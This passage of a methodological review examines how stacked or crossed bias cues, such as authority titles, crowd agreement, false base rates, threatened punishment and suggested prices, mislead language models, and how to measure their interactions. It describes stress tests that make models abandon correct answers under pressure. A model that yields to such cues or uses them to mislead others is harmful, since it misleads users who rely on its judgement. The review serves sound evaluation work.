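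Using the same cases in all four cells helps because it makes hard questions equally common in each. For each case, the tester can calculate the interaction by adding the errors in the cells with both cues and no cue, then subtracting the errors in the two cells with one cue. The interactions are then averaged over the cases. If the correlation between errors in any two cells were 0.25, the standard error with 500 cases would fall from 3.4 points to 2.9.

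Jadhav and colleagues gave each model the same 164 programming problems under every prompt and compared prompts with McNemar's test. The test leaves out problems on which two prompts give the same result and checks whether the rest favour one prompt more than chance would explain. The same logic applies to the loan example, with its eleven changes to rejection and one to approval. Because the test compares only two prompts, it can show that a combination does worse than a single instruction, but not that it does worse than the sum of the separate effects. For GPT-4o-mini, Jadhav and colleagues compared the best single instruction with the worst combination of three, and choosing these extremes makes a significant difference more likely.

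### Keeping other differences out

Adding a cue also makes the prompt longer and may turn a single question into a conversation, and either change could affect the answer. To measure this, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight models with no preceding user message, with a neutral one, and with one that showed a cognitive bias. They scored the results with the formula by Malberg and colleagues, ignoring the sign.

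The neutral message alone changed the average score in all eight models, raising it in seven and lowering it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.350 without a message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. Without the neutral version for comparison, the biased message would have appeared to increase the model's bias by 0.051, although its content reduced it by 0.035. Because the score does not record direction, the rise after a neutral message may partly reflect more erratic answers. A biased message could also make answers more erratic, which is another reason to include a neutral one.

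The best control in a crossed experiment replaces each missing cue with a neutral sentence of similar length. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, did this with hints about a user's race, gender or age. Their mixed conversations had two hints of one kind and two of another. The comparison versions kept one pair and replaced the other with neutral remarks, so every conversation had the same number of messages, and each kind of hint it contained appeared twice. They also randomized the order of the hints, which matters because a model may give more weight to whatever it reads last.

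The tester also needs a control to separate the effect of combining biases from the effect of repetition. They can add one prompt in which two specialists endorse the wrong diagnosis and another in which the user states their belief in it twice. If either prompt produces as many errors as the one with both the specialist and the user, combining the two biases has no effect beyond that of repetition.

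The tester also has to know which answer each cue favours. If a specialist endorses one wrong answer and the user endorses another, both cues raise the error rate but compete with each other, so it is better to count how often the model gives each answer than to count errors. Human experiments do not reliably predict which way a cue will push a model, but testing the model with that cue alone shows the direction. Weerasekara and colleagues also reversed the order of the answer options in half their cases, so that a preference for the first or last option would not look like an effect of the cue.

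Flip rates and other unsigned measures need one more correction, because the flip rate for each single cue includes some of the noise floor. Adding the two rates counts this noise twice, while the rate for both cues together includes it only once, so the combination tends to look sub-additive. Yan and colleagues found a joint effect 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate ones. They measured it as a distance between sets of film recommendations, which could have the same problem if any small change to the conversation alters the films recommended.

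Finally, a study that tests many combinations will find some interactions by chance. Five cues form ten pairs, and testing each pair on eight models makes 80 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about four would appear significant even if no interaction existed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.06%. Yan and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Testing only a few combinations, chosen in advance, also helps.

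### More than two cues

A crossed experiment tests every combination of cues. If each cue is either present or absent, k cues give 2ᵏ cells, so three cues require 8 and five require 32. Changing one cue at a time needs far fewer prompts but cannot reveal interactions. *BiAxisBias* (2026) acknowledges that its main set of 18 conditions has this limitation, and examines interactions in a separate 24-cell grid that crosses three tasks with two perspectives, two roles and two sentiments. The grid has about 200 responses per cell for each of seven models.

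Three cues have three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction, which is

p₁₁₁ − p₁₁₀ − p₁₀₁ − p₀₁₁ + p₁₀₀ + p₀₁₀ + p₀₀₁ − p₀₀₀.

It measures how much the interaction between two of the cues changes when the third is present. This is different from asking whether three cues together do more than the sum of their separate effects. The answer to that question is

p₁₁₁ − p₁₀₀ − p₀₁₀ − p₀₀₁ + 2p₀₀₀,

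which combines the three-way interaction with all three pairwise ones. Jadhav and colleagues calculate this second quantity but call it a three-way interaction. A large value could come entirely from two of the instructions, with the third making no difference. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* proposes a way to divide such a total among the combinations that produce it.

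The formula also counts the baseline twice, so any error in the baseline is doubled. If chance lowered a model's baseline score by 3 points, every combination of three instructions would appear 6 points worse than predicted. All eight combinations that Jadhav and colleagues tested on GPT-4o-mini scored below the additive prediction, but these results are not independent, because they share one baseline, measured with a single answer to each problem.

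A full experiment with five cues has 32 cells, so 500 cases per cell would require 16,000 answers from each model. To measure only pairwise interactions, the tester could spread about 2,000 answers across the 32 cells and average each interaction over the presence and absence of the other three cues. This would estimate every interaction roughly as precisely as a separate experiment on that pair with 500 cases in each of its four cells. But these averages may not apply to a prompt that contains only two of the cues. To estimate the interaction in that prompt, the tester needs enough cases in the four cells where the other three cues are absent.

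## Do prompts with several biases mislead models more than prompts with one?

Two studies from 2025 and 2026 used a simpler design than a crossed experiment. They put several cues into one prompt, all pushing the model towards the same answer. This design can show whether several cues mislead a model more than one does, but it is harder to tell whether their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

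Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, used questions from finance, health and law, each with two possible answers. In finance, the model had to decide whether a sentence from a meeting of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee was "hawkish" (leaning towards higher rates) or "dovish" (leaning towards lower ones). The health questions came from the abstracts of medical papers, and the legal ones were about citizenship and the granting of licences.

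The researchers wrote three cues that all favoured the wrong answer. In the "availability" cue, they told the model that 70% of the questions had that answer. In the "bandwagon" cue, they told it that most people thought the answer was correct. In the "loss aversion" cue, they threatened severe punishment for wrongly choosing the other answer and promised none for wrongly choosing this one. The table shows accuracy on the finance questions.

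| Model | No cue | Availability | Bandwagon | Loss aversion | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% | 52.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.0% | 69.2% | 46.8% | 79.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100.0% | 84.2% | 85.6% | 90.5% | 73.8% |

All three models did worse with all three cues together than with any single cue, and the same was true in health and law. GPT-4o's accuracy with all three cues was 0% in health and 9% in law. A later version of the paper attributes the Llama scores to Llama 3.1 70B and adds results for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model is an exception, because adding the other two cues to the bandwagon cue did not lower its accuracy on the finance questions, which was 54.6% with the bandwagon cue alone and 54.8% with all three.

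### More than the sum of the cues?

Let b be the accuracy without cues, s₁, s₂ and s₃ the scores with one cue each, and j the score with all three. The loss from the stacked prompt, b − j, is larger than the three separate losses added together whenever

b < (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ − j)/2.

For GPT-4o in finance, the joint loss in percentage points is larger than the sum of the separate losses for any baseline below 104%, and so for every possible baseline. With the actual baseline of 98%, the separate losses add up to 67 points, and the loss from the stacked prompt was 79.

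GPT-3.5's joint loss was 95.4 points, slightly more than the 95.2-point sum of its separate losses. The right-hand side is 97.1% and the baseline was 97.0%, so one more correct answer among the 500 baseline questions would have made the result sub-additive instead of super-additive. Llama's joint loss was 26 points, clearly smaller than the 40-point sum of its separate losses.

The GPT-4o result is less firm than it looks, because Lyu and colleagues gave that model only 100 questions per version. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for its 12-point excess runs from about −4 to 28. The other two models answered 500 questions per version, which is enough to make Llama's shortfall unlikely to be chance. (One of Llama's scores, 90.5%, is impossible for a single pass through 500 questions, so it may be a misprint, but a small correction would not change this.)

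If the effects of the three cues added in log-odds, GPT-4o's accuracy would have fallen to about 2%. It fell to 19%, so the joint effect was sub-additive on this scale. It would have been super-additive if the baseline accuracy had been below about 93.8%. GPT-4o got two of the 100 baseline questions wrong, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 93% to nearly 100%, so the data don't establish whether the joint effect was sub-additive or super-additive. GPT-3.5's result was also sub-additive in log-odds, again by less than the margin of error.

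The health and legal questions provide little evidence about whether the biases reinforce each other. In all six combinations of model and task, the prompt with all three cues lowered accuracy by less than the sum of the losses from each cue alone. But in five of them, that sum was larger than the model's accuracy without cues, so the combined loss could not have matched it. For example, GPT-3.5 got 93.4% of the health questions right without cues, and the three separate losses added up to 174 points. The exception was GPT-3.5 on the legal questions, where the separate losses added up to 81 points out of a possible 94 and the combined prompt lowered accuracy by 72.

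Even where the stacked prompt had a larger effect than the three cues' separate effects added together, the experiment cannot show which cues were responsible. Lyu and colleagues tested five of the eight possible combinations and left out all three pairs. For example, the extra effect on GPT-4o in finance might come entirely from combining the threat of punishment with the opinion of the crowd. The study also had no prompt that repeated one cue three times, so it could not rule out an effect of repetition.

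Prompts with several cues are still useful as a stress test. A bank that wants to know whether a model can withstand a misleading message should include a few such prompts in its tests, because GPT-4o's score of 19% could not have been predicted from its 88% and 87% with the first two cues. But if the model fails on one of these prompts, the bank won't know which sentence to look for.

### Are these cues biases?

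The wording of the three cues does not fully match the biases they are named after. Availability bias comes from examples that are vivid or easy to recall, but the availability cue gives no examples. It states a base rate, and a true base rate is evidence. If 70% of the answers in a set of questions are B, a model that is 90% sure of A on the facts of the case should still be about 79% sure of it. The base rate should therefore change the model's answer only when the model was already close to undecided. The model makes an error if it gives the figure too much weight, or if it believes the figure at all.

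The loss-aversion cue is more troublesome. Suppose a model is 95% sure that A is right. Choosing A carries a 5% chance of severe punishment, and choosing B carries none. The prompt offers no reward for a right answer, so a model that took the stated penalties at face value would choose B every time. Doctors often face similarly lopsided penalties, and they can reasonably order a scan for a disease that the patient probably does not have.

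GPT-4o's accuracy on the health questions fell from 94% to 4% with this cue alone. The model may have misjudged the evidence, or it may have judged it correctly but given the answer that the prompt made safest. Asking for a probability as well as a choice would help distinguish the two. If the model still gave A a probability of 95%, the cue would have changed its goal without changing its judgement of the evidence.

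This matters for the combined result because the loss-aversion cue hurt GPT-4o's performance in finance more than the other two cues put together. If that cue changes the task from finding the right answer to finding the safe one, part of the joint effect doesn't come from biases reinforcing each other. The combined prompt also contains none of the three biases discussed so far. The bandwagon cue comes closest because it appeals to other people's opinion, but it relies on their number rather than their expertise.

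### Removing the cues before answering

Lyu and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test a remedy. They built on self-help, a technique from *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024) in which a model rewrites a prompt to remove the bias and then answers the new version. Self-help rewrites the prompt only once, and they suspected that one rewrite would often miss a cue if the prompt contained several.

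In their method, the model first splits the prompt into sentences and decides whether any of them might distort a decision. If it finds one, it works out which bias is involved and why, then rewrites the prompt using that analysis. It repeats these steps on the new prompt until it finds nothing more to correct, and then answers the question.

The next table shows the finance results.

| Model | Three cues, no remedy | Three cues, one rewrite | Three cues, repeated rewriting | No cue, no remedy | No cue, repeated rewriting |
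|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% | 45.6% | 84.8% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 77.4% | 89.8% | 100.0% | 90.0% |

In health and law, repeated rewriting also did better than a single rewrite on every prompt that stacked several biases. The largest gap was for GPT-3.5 in law, where repeated rewriting scored 78.4% and a single rewrite scored 12.4%. In one example, a single rewrite removed the false base rate and added an instruction not to fear punishment, but it left in the claim about what most people believed. The model still gave the wrong answer.

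Simpler remedies were unreliable. A warning to "be mindful of not being biased by cognitive bias" raised GPT-4o's score on stacked prompts from 19% to 50% in finance and from 9% to 33% in law, but the score in health stayed at zero. Lyu and colleagues also had three copies of a model debate the answer. For GPT-3.5, this lowered accuracy on the stacked legal prompts from 21.8% to 9.6%, perhaps because all three copies received the same misleading sentences and reinforced each other's mistakes.

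The rewriting lowers accuracy when a prompt has no cues to remove. GPT-3.5 lost 14 points on ordinary finance questions, 17 in health and 13 in law. Rewriting can also lose the original question. In one case, a single rewrite turned a request to classify a sentence about trade deficits into a request for "insight" on their effects, and the model then chose the wrong category. If every prompt contains either all three cues or none, repeated rewriting improves GPT-3.5's overall accuracy in finance only when more than about 14% of prompts contain the cues. For Llama, which loses 10 points on prompts without cues and gains 16 on prompts with all three, the threshold is about 38%.

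GPT-4o lost nothing on clean prompts in finance and law, and only 3 points in health, presumably because a stronger model is better at recognising that a prompt needs no correction.

Lyu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with parts of the method removed. Without the first step, which also meant rewriting only once, its score on stacked legal prompts fell from 78.4% to 43.2%. Without the analysis of the bias, it fell to 63.4%. In health, removing the analysis made almost no difference to the score on stacked prompts, but removing the first step reduced it from 71.2% to 35.0%. Self-help scored 51.6%, so analysing the bias and rewriting once can do worse than rewriting with no analysis.

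The remedy deletes the cues, so it does not make the model better at resisting them. Each cue was a separate sentence that added nothing to the question, so it was easy to find and safe to remove. All the cues also pointed to the wrong answer, so the gains do not show whether useful evidence, such as a specialist's correct diagnosis, would be kept. Dietrich's remedies have the same limitation. The slant in a patient's account, as in the experiment by Zuo and colleagues, would be harder to remove because it is mixed in with the facts.

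The latest version of the paper, *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), reports bias scores instead of accuracy. The method still has the lowest average bias score, both with one cue and with several. The earlier accuracy figures are more useful for judging whether the effects of the cues add up, but they come from models several generations old, so the sizes of the accuracy losses may not apply to current ones.

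### Five shortcuts in one sentence

Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on MB-Ben, a benchmark they introduced in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

The cues are textual shortcuts and have little to do with human psychology. In the collections of sentence pairs that researchers use for training, a hypothesis that repeats most of the premise's words usually follows from it. A model can learn to answer "entailment" whenever it sees the overlap, without working out what the sentences mean. Sun and colleagues used five features that pushed GPT-5.1 towards "entailment":

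- the hypothesis is much shorter than the premise;
- one of the sentences contains a speculative word such as "might" or "probably";
- the sentences share most of their words;
- the sentences are very similar in meaning, according to an automatic measure;
- the hypothesis says "he" about a person in a mostly male occupation.

In one set of 6,000 items, every item had all five features, and in another set of 6,000, each item had three of the five, chosen at random. Each label applied to a third of the items in both sets, so a model that always answered "entailment" would score 33.3%.

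| Model | Three cues, no reasoning | Five cues, no reasoning | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 61.1% | 82.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 55.8% | 87.9% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1% | 53.2% | 71.4% | 53.8% |

Every model did worse with five cues, whether reasoning was on or off. GPT-5.1 with reasoning fell the most, by 31 points. The paper gives two figures for Qwen3 without reasoning on the three-cue set, 59.1% here and 68.6% in another table, so small differences between models may not be reliable. The 6,000 items also reuse 200 pairs of verb phrases in a handful of templates, so they amount to far fewer than 6,000 independent tests.

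Sun and colleagues conclude that simple biases amplify one another when they all favour the same answer. Accuracy does fall, but something other than amplification could explain it.

### Who is "he"?

In one of the benchmark's examples, the premise is that Alex, a constable, patrols the city every day to document its buildings and road layouts. The hypothesis is that "he" probably patrols the city to document its buildings. The official label is "neutral" because the premise does not specify Alex's gender and constables can be women.

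This is defensible if "he" adds a claim that Alex is a man. But most readers would take "he" to mean Alex, since nobody else has been mentioned, and would judge only whether the statement about the patrol is true. On that reading the answer is "entailment". The models' instructions are only to choose one of the three labels, and don't specify whether a pronoun counts as a claim about gender.

Every neutral item in the five-cue set depends on whether "he" is the person just named. The templates for neutral and entailed items differ mainly in whether the premise itself calls the person "he", and Sun and colleagues filled the neutral ones with verb phrases that would otherwise produce an entailment. A model that always took "he" to be the person just named would therefore get every neutral item wrong and could score at most 66.7%. All eight scores on the five-cue set are below that, and Claude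 Opus 4.7 with reasoning is within 3.3 points of it.

GPT-5.1 does seem to read the pronoun this way. When Sun and colleagues tested the gender cue separately, the model answered "neutral" only 6.3% of the time, although a third of the items were neutral. So it missed at least four-fifths of the neutral items, even though the prompts deliberately included only one of the five cues.

Disputed labels could also explain part of the drop between the two sets. If the three cues were drawn evenly, the gender cue would appear in 60% of the three-cue items and all of the five-cue items. A model that rejected the official label whenever it depended on "he" would then lose 20 points on the first set and 33 on the second, a 13-point drop in accuracy without any change in how easily it was misled. This explanation does not fit perfectly, because GPT-5.1 with reasoning got only 12% of the three-cue items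 wrong, not 20%. It also does not account for the whole drop, which ranged from 18 to 31 points for the four models with reasoning.

Some of the errors must also have been on items whose labels do not depend on the pronoun. GPT-5.1 with reasoning got 42.9% of the five-cue items wrong, and the neutral items can account for at most 33.3 points of that, so at least 9.6 points came from the other items. For Claude Opus 4.7, the minimum is 3.3 points. Sun and colleagues found much higher error rates on contradictions than on entailments, which suggests that the cues drew models towards "entailment".

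A few of the contradictions are debatable too. In one, the premise is that Avery will organise holiday meals only if 30 food boxes are delivered by 10 December, and that "the warehouse" has received 11 boxes. The hypothesis is that Avery perhaps organised the meals after delivering 30 boxes by that date. Sun and colleagues call this a contradiction, though the premise does not strictly rule out a delivery elsewhere.

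Replacing "he" in the hypothesis with the person's name would test how much the pronoun matters. The rest of the sentence would stay almost unchanged, and each disputed item would become a clear entailment. If a model's answers stayed the same, it had already been treating "he" as a reference to that person. The contradictions would keep their labels, so they would show how far the other cues mislead a model when gender is not in dispute.

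### A fall without a baseline

MB-Ben does not include the same sentences without the cues, or with only one of them. Sun and colleagues compare it with HANS, an older benchmark that controls only for shared words, and most models scored higher on HANS. But HANS contains different sentences, so a lower score on MB-Ben could reflect harder items. Gemma 3 27B scored 73.7% on HANS and 71.8% with MB-Ben's three cues, which is little evidence that going from one cue to three made much difference to that model.

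The single-cue tests allow a rough check of the claim that the cues amplify each other. On samples where a third of the items were entailments, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" 39% to 43% of the time with each of the first four features and 59% of the time with the gender cue. These rates exceed one-third by a total of 55 percentage points, so if the effects simply added up, the model would answer "entailment" on about 88% of items with all five features.

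The actual figure was lower. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 got 44.2% of the five-cue items wrong. Even if every error was a false "entailment", it gave that answer at most 77.5% of the time. On this comparison, the five cues together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The comparison is rough because the single-cue tests used different sentences. The sum may also count some of the same effect twice, because sentences that share most of their words usually have similar meanings too.

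A crossed experiment would be difficult for some of these features. Removing the overlap between two sentences requires rewriting one of them, which may change whether one follows from the other. The speculative word and the pronoun are easier to vary. A tester could write each contradiction with "he might", "he", "Avery might" and "Avery", and compare the four error rates on otherwise identical sentences.

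### Reasoning, size and correction

Reasoning raised scores on the three-cue set by 17 points for GPT-5.1 and 12 for Qwen3, but by less than one point for Claude Opus 4.7. On the five-cue set, it raised scores by only 0.6 to 2.3 points. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that longer reasoning is a poor defence against several biases at once. We would also expect such small gains if many of the errors were disagreements about the labels, because a model that reads "he" as Alex will still read it that way after checking the sentence again.

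Within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model gave "entailment" a slightly lower average probability than the 8-billion-parameter model did. The pattern with size was less regular across families. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.2% on the five-cue set, barely more than it would have scored by answering "entailment" every time. Gemma 3 27B did worse than the much larger Qwen3-235B on that set when the prompt gave no examples, but better when it included three.

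Those three examples were ordinary sentence pairs, one for each label, with no mention of bias. They raised Gemma's five-cue score from 46.7% to 59.6%. Without examples, none of the four existing debiasing methods that Sun and colleagues tried improved the score as much. The best method, which identified items on which a model relied on a shortcut and used them to correct its later answers, brought the score to 52.2%.

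Another method, batch calibration, estimates which label a model favours across a batch of questions and adjusts for it. This raised Llama's score from 34.2% to 41.9% but Qwen3's only from 53.2% to 53.9%. The adjustment should help most when a model answers "entailment" almost regardless of the sentences, which would explain why Llama gained more.

### Cues that favour different answers

Real prompts can push models in different directions, so Sun and colleagues also looked at pairs of sentences with a similar meaning but few words in common. The similar meaning pushes models towards "entailment", and the small number of shared words pushes them towards "neutral". They took 6,000 such pairs from an existing collection, along with 6,000 that had only the first feature and 6,000 that had only the second.

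| Model | Few shared words | Similar meaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.5% | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2% | 64.9% | 65.3% |

Both models did best when the two features appeared together. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that the features' effects partly cancel out. The models scored 2.8 and 4.1 points higher on these pairs than on pairs with few shared words, and these differences are too large to be due to chance. They scored only 0.7 and 0.4 points higher than on pairs with a similar meaning, which is within the margin of error.

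Cancellation is plausible, but the three sets again contain different sentences, and those with both features may be easier. Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether opposing cues cancel. If they do, the share of "entailment" answers should be closer to its true value in the third set than in the set with only the cue that favours "entailment", and the same should hold for "neutral" answers and their cue.

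## Do the effects add up when two cues are varied independently?

In people, the effect of a frame can depend on who presents it, in which case the effects of source and frame do not simply add up. The political scientist James Druckman found in 2001 that the framing of an issue changed people's opinions when it came from a source they considered credible, but not when it came from one they distrusted. *Investigating the Limits of Framing Effects*, which describes an online experiment around the German federal election of 2013, also reports that a more credible media source can strengthen a frame's effect.

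None of the language-model experiments described here repeats this test, and none varies authority, framing and confirmation independently in a single design. Most combine authority with another cue, such as the agreement of several people or a suggested price.

### One title among six peers

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, mostly on logic, science and common misconceptions. Each model answered a question, read what six other people had supposedly answered, and then answered again. In the "mixed" version, three of the six gave the right answer and the other three gave different wrong ones. In the "all wrong" version, all six gave the same wrong answer. The researchers ran both versions with no titles and with one of the six people given a title, such as "team leader" or "research director".

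The table shows how often a right first answer became wrong. The last column is the interaction in percentage points.

| Model | Mixed | Mixed, one title | All wrong | All wrong, one title | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 6.8% | 95.5% | 96.8% | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 25.3% | 79.6% | 85.2% | −1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 55.6% | 61.3% | 64.0% | −1.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 16.2% | 18.4% | 18.4% | −5.7 |
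| All four | 15.6% | 20.6% | 62.9% | 65.0% | −2.9 |

Across all four models, the title alone raised the share of right answers overturned by 5.0 points, and unanimous wrong peers alone raised it by 47.3. If these effects added up, the two cues together would have overturned 67.9% of right answers. They overturned 65.0%, more than either cue alone but 2.9 points less than the sum.

The joint effect was also sub-additive in log-odds. The title multiplied the odds of losing a right answer by about 1.40 when the peers were mixed, and by about 1.10 when they were all wrong. But if the cues caused errors independently, the expected rate would be 65.1%, almost exactly what Qu and colleagues observed. On that reading, the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects only because either cue alone would have caused some of the same errors.

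A ceiling effect explains part of the shortfall, because unanimous peers overturned 95.5% of Qwen's right answers and left the title at most 4.5 points to add. The ceiling effect cannot explain the result for Gemma, which kept more than 80% of its right answers against six wrong peers and did no worse when one of them had a title. In Llama and Mistral, the title's effect on the odds hardly changed, falling from 1.56 to 1.48 and from 1.17 to 1.12. Much of the larger fall in the overall figures therefore comes from Gemma and from averaging over very different models. Qu and colleagues included the interaction in their regression, but the paper doesn't report its estimated size, leaving that to the published code.

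The mixed version already contains six opinions, so it is also not a true baseline. In a separate test, the models changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers said only that they were unsure.

### Which answer did the team leader give?

When all six peers are wrong, the one with the title must be wrong too, but the paper does not say which answer that person gave in the mixed version. If the researchers picked the person at random, the title supported the right answer half the time, and the 5-point effect is an average over right and wrong endorsements. Assuming that a right endorsement never drove a model away from a right answer, the wrong endorsements must then have added at least 10 points. The additive prediction for a title that always supports the wrong answer would rise to at least 72.9%, and the shortfall would grow from 2.9 points to at least 7.9.

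The same uncertainty affects the answers that models corrected. With mixed peers, the title lowered the share of wrong first answers that became right from 32.7% to 30.4%. When all six peers were right, it raised the share from 51.5% to 54.0%. Because the effect changes direction, no change of scale can remove this interaction. But the reversal would be expected if the person with the title sometimes supported a wrong answer in the mixed version and always supported the right one in the other.

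Qu and colleagues also set people with titles against people without them. As the number with titles rose from one to five, models became about 30 points more likely to switch to the titled group's answer when it was right and 28 points more likely when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that titles sway models regardless of accuracy. But there were always six people, so the titled group also grew from a minority of one to a majority of five. Repeating the test without titles would show how much of the rise came from group size alone.

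The paper mainly concludes that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with mixed peers, six wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47.3 points, while six right peers raised the rate of corrections by 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. The mixed peers also favour the right answer by three votes to one over any other, so the baseline already includes some of the benefit of right peers.

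When six peers were wrong, asking the models to reason step by step reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5%. But it also reduced corrections from 52.7% to 32.5% when six peers were right. The instructions against agreeing with users that Shapira's team tested had the same side effect.

### Conformity without a crowd

Researchers call it conformity when a model goes along with a group. But a prompt with six wrong peers also repeats a wrong answer six times, and a model might respond to the repetition even if the answer weren't attributed to anyone. In July 2026, two of the same researchers tested this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026). They used the same pool of questions with six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After each model's first answer, they inserted six lines supporting the wrong option that the model rated most likely. In one version, the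 lines read "The answer is B", with no speaker. In others, the same words came from numbered people or from a panel of expert professors. In another version, three lines supported the right answer and three the wrong one.

| Source of the lines | Right answers lost, six wrong lines | Right answers lost, three right and three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | 66.5% | 44.3% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 36.5% |
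| Expert professors | 79.4% | 39.6% |

When no answer was suggested, a request to double-check overturned 10.3% of right answers, and six neutral reminders overturned 19.7%. The unattributed lines overturned 66.5%, compared with 57.4% for the lines from numbered people. A study that tested only the lines from numbered people might have attributed their whole effect to social pressure.

In a smaller test with two of the models, a single unattributed line overturned 91.6% of right answers, more than six identical lines (74.7%), six different speakers (62.7%) or a single named speaker (51.3%). Hu and Qu suggest that one line looks like a concise hint, whereas many identical lines look like a fault in the text. This makes it risky to treat several matching answers as several votes, especially if they come from copies of one model or from web pages that copied each other.

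The model may still infer a source for the unattributed version. The line appears in a message that asks for a final answer, so the model could take it for the user's own opinion or an answer key. Hu and Qu reply that the wrong answer still overturned 67.7% of right ones when they presented it as part of a corrupted log. Describing the text as an unrelated random string weakened the effect much more. In another test with two models, this description reduced the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%, which is still high for text that the prompt calls irrelevant.

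When all six unattributed lines gave the right answer, the models still switched away from 25.7% of their initially correct answers. Some of the lost answers therefore weren't due to conformity, and simply inserting the text seems to have disrupted them. Most of the changes caused by wrong lines do look like persuasion, though, because the probability of the suggested option rose by an average of 79 percentage points when a right answer turned wrong.

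### Experts who agree and experts who don't

The same table contains a second crossed experiment, which varies the speakers' expertise and their agreement. Replacing numbered people with experts added 22.0 points when all six were wrong and 3.1 when they were evenly split. The interaction is +18.9 points. It is also super-additive in log-odds, because expertise multiplied the odds of an error by 2.9 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. This looks like the opposite of what Qu and colleagues found.

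The contradiction may come from where the labels were. Suppose that every ordinary speaker shifts the log-odds by w towards the answer they support, and that an expert shifts them by w + d. The effect of making all the speakers experts is then

6(w + d) − 6w = 6d when all six support the wrong answer, and

3(w + d) − 3(w + d) − (3w − 3w) = 0 when they are evenly split.

The interaction is large even though every endorsement has the same weight whatever the others say, because the added expertise in the split version supports both sides and cancels out. If instead one person has a title and always supports the wrong answer, the title should add d whether or not the others agree, so there should be no interaction in log-odds. The two studies could therefore get opposite results from models that combine the evidence in the same way.

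In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions and told them that one, three, five or nine others had all given the same answer. The others were described as friends, experts or other language models. Each group's answer was randomly chosen to be right half the time, so it carried no information about the correct answer.

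When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the models followed them on 36.5% of reading questions, compared with 16.0% when nine language models gave it. The models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong without any suggestion, so the nine language models made little difference. On moral judgements, the rates were 63.9% for experts and 38.7% for language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

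Larger groups were more persuasive, but the group's label mattered more. In the regression by Bajaj and Tiganj, calling the group experts rather than language models multiplied the odds of agreement by 2.7. Going from one member to nine multiplied the odds by only about 1.4, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms. Qu and colleagues concluded that agreement matters more than authority, but they compared a split group with a unanimous one and gave a title to one person in six. In Bajaj and Tiganj's study, every group was unanimous and the label covered all its members. Neither study shows which cue is stronger in general, because that depends on how much of each cue the researchers used.

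For Llama, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the shift in log-odds. On reading questions, nine wrong experts moved it by 7.97 towards their answer, nine language models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. By the formula for independent sources, nine people should produce a shift of 7.97 if each is right 71% of the time. The equivalent accuracy is 60% for language models and 56% for friends. None of these is an excessive level of trust in one source. But a model can become almost certain of a wrong answer if it treats nine such sources as independent, even when they may share a source, such as a textbook.

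In a second experiment, the tested models were shown opposite answers from one human and one other language model. When the human was an expert, the tested models changed their answers on only 7% to 13% of questions, but 81% to 95% of those changes were towards the expert's answer. When the human was a friend, most changes were towards the other language model's answer. The experiment shows which of two conflicting sources a model follows more often, but not whether a lone expert can outweigh a crowd, because each side had only one member.

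### A suggested price and who suggested it

Numerical answers show bias in more detail than right-or-wrong answers, because a model can move part of the way towards a suggested number. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Maxime Cohen and Eddy Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to price a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. The prompt described the product, its costs and its competitors. Without a suggested price, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT recommended $56.97.

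The researchers then added a sentence saying that someone had suggested a price. They ran each combination of eight prices and seven sources 300 times. The sources included an intern, a manager and the consulting firm McKinsey. With variations in timing and product description, the study collected more than 350,000 recommendations. The table shows how many dollars the average price moved for two of the sources. Where a row gives two prices, the first is for Claude and the second for GPT.

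| Suggested price | Claude, intern | Claude, McKinsey | GPT, intern | GPT, McKinsey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −1.62 | −1.16 | −4.02 | −5.80 |
| $52 / $47 | −2.66 | −7.92 | −0.66 | −7.60 |
| $65 / $58 (the model's own median) | +0.99 | +0.57 | +6.07 | +1.42 |
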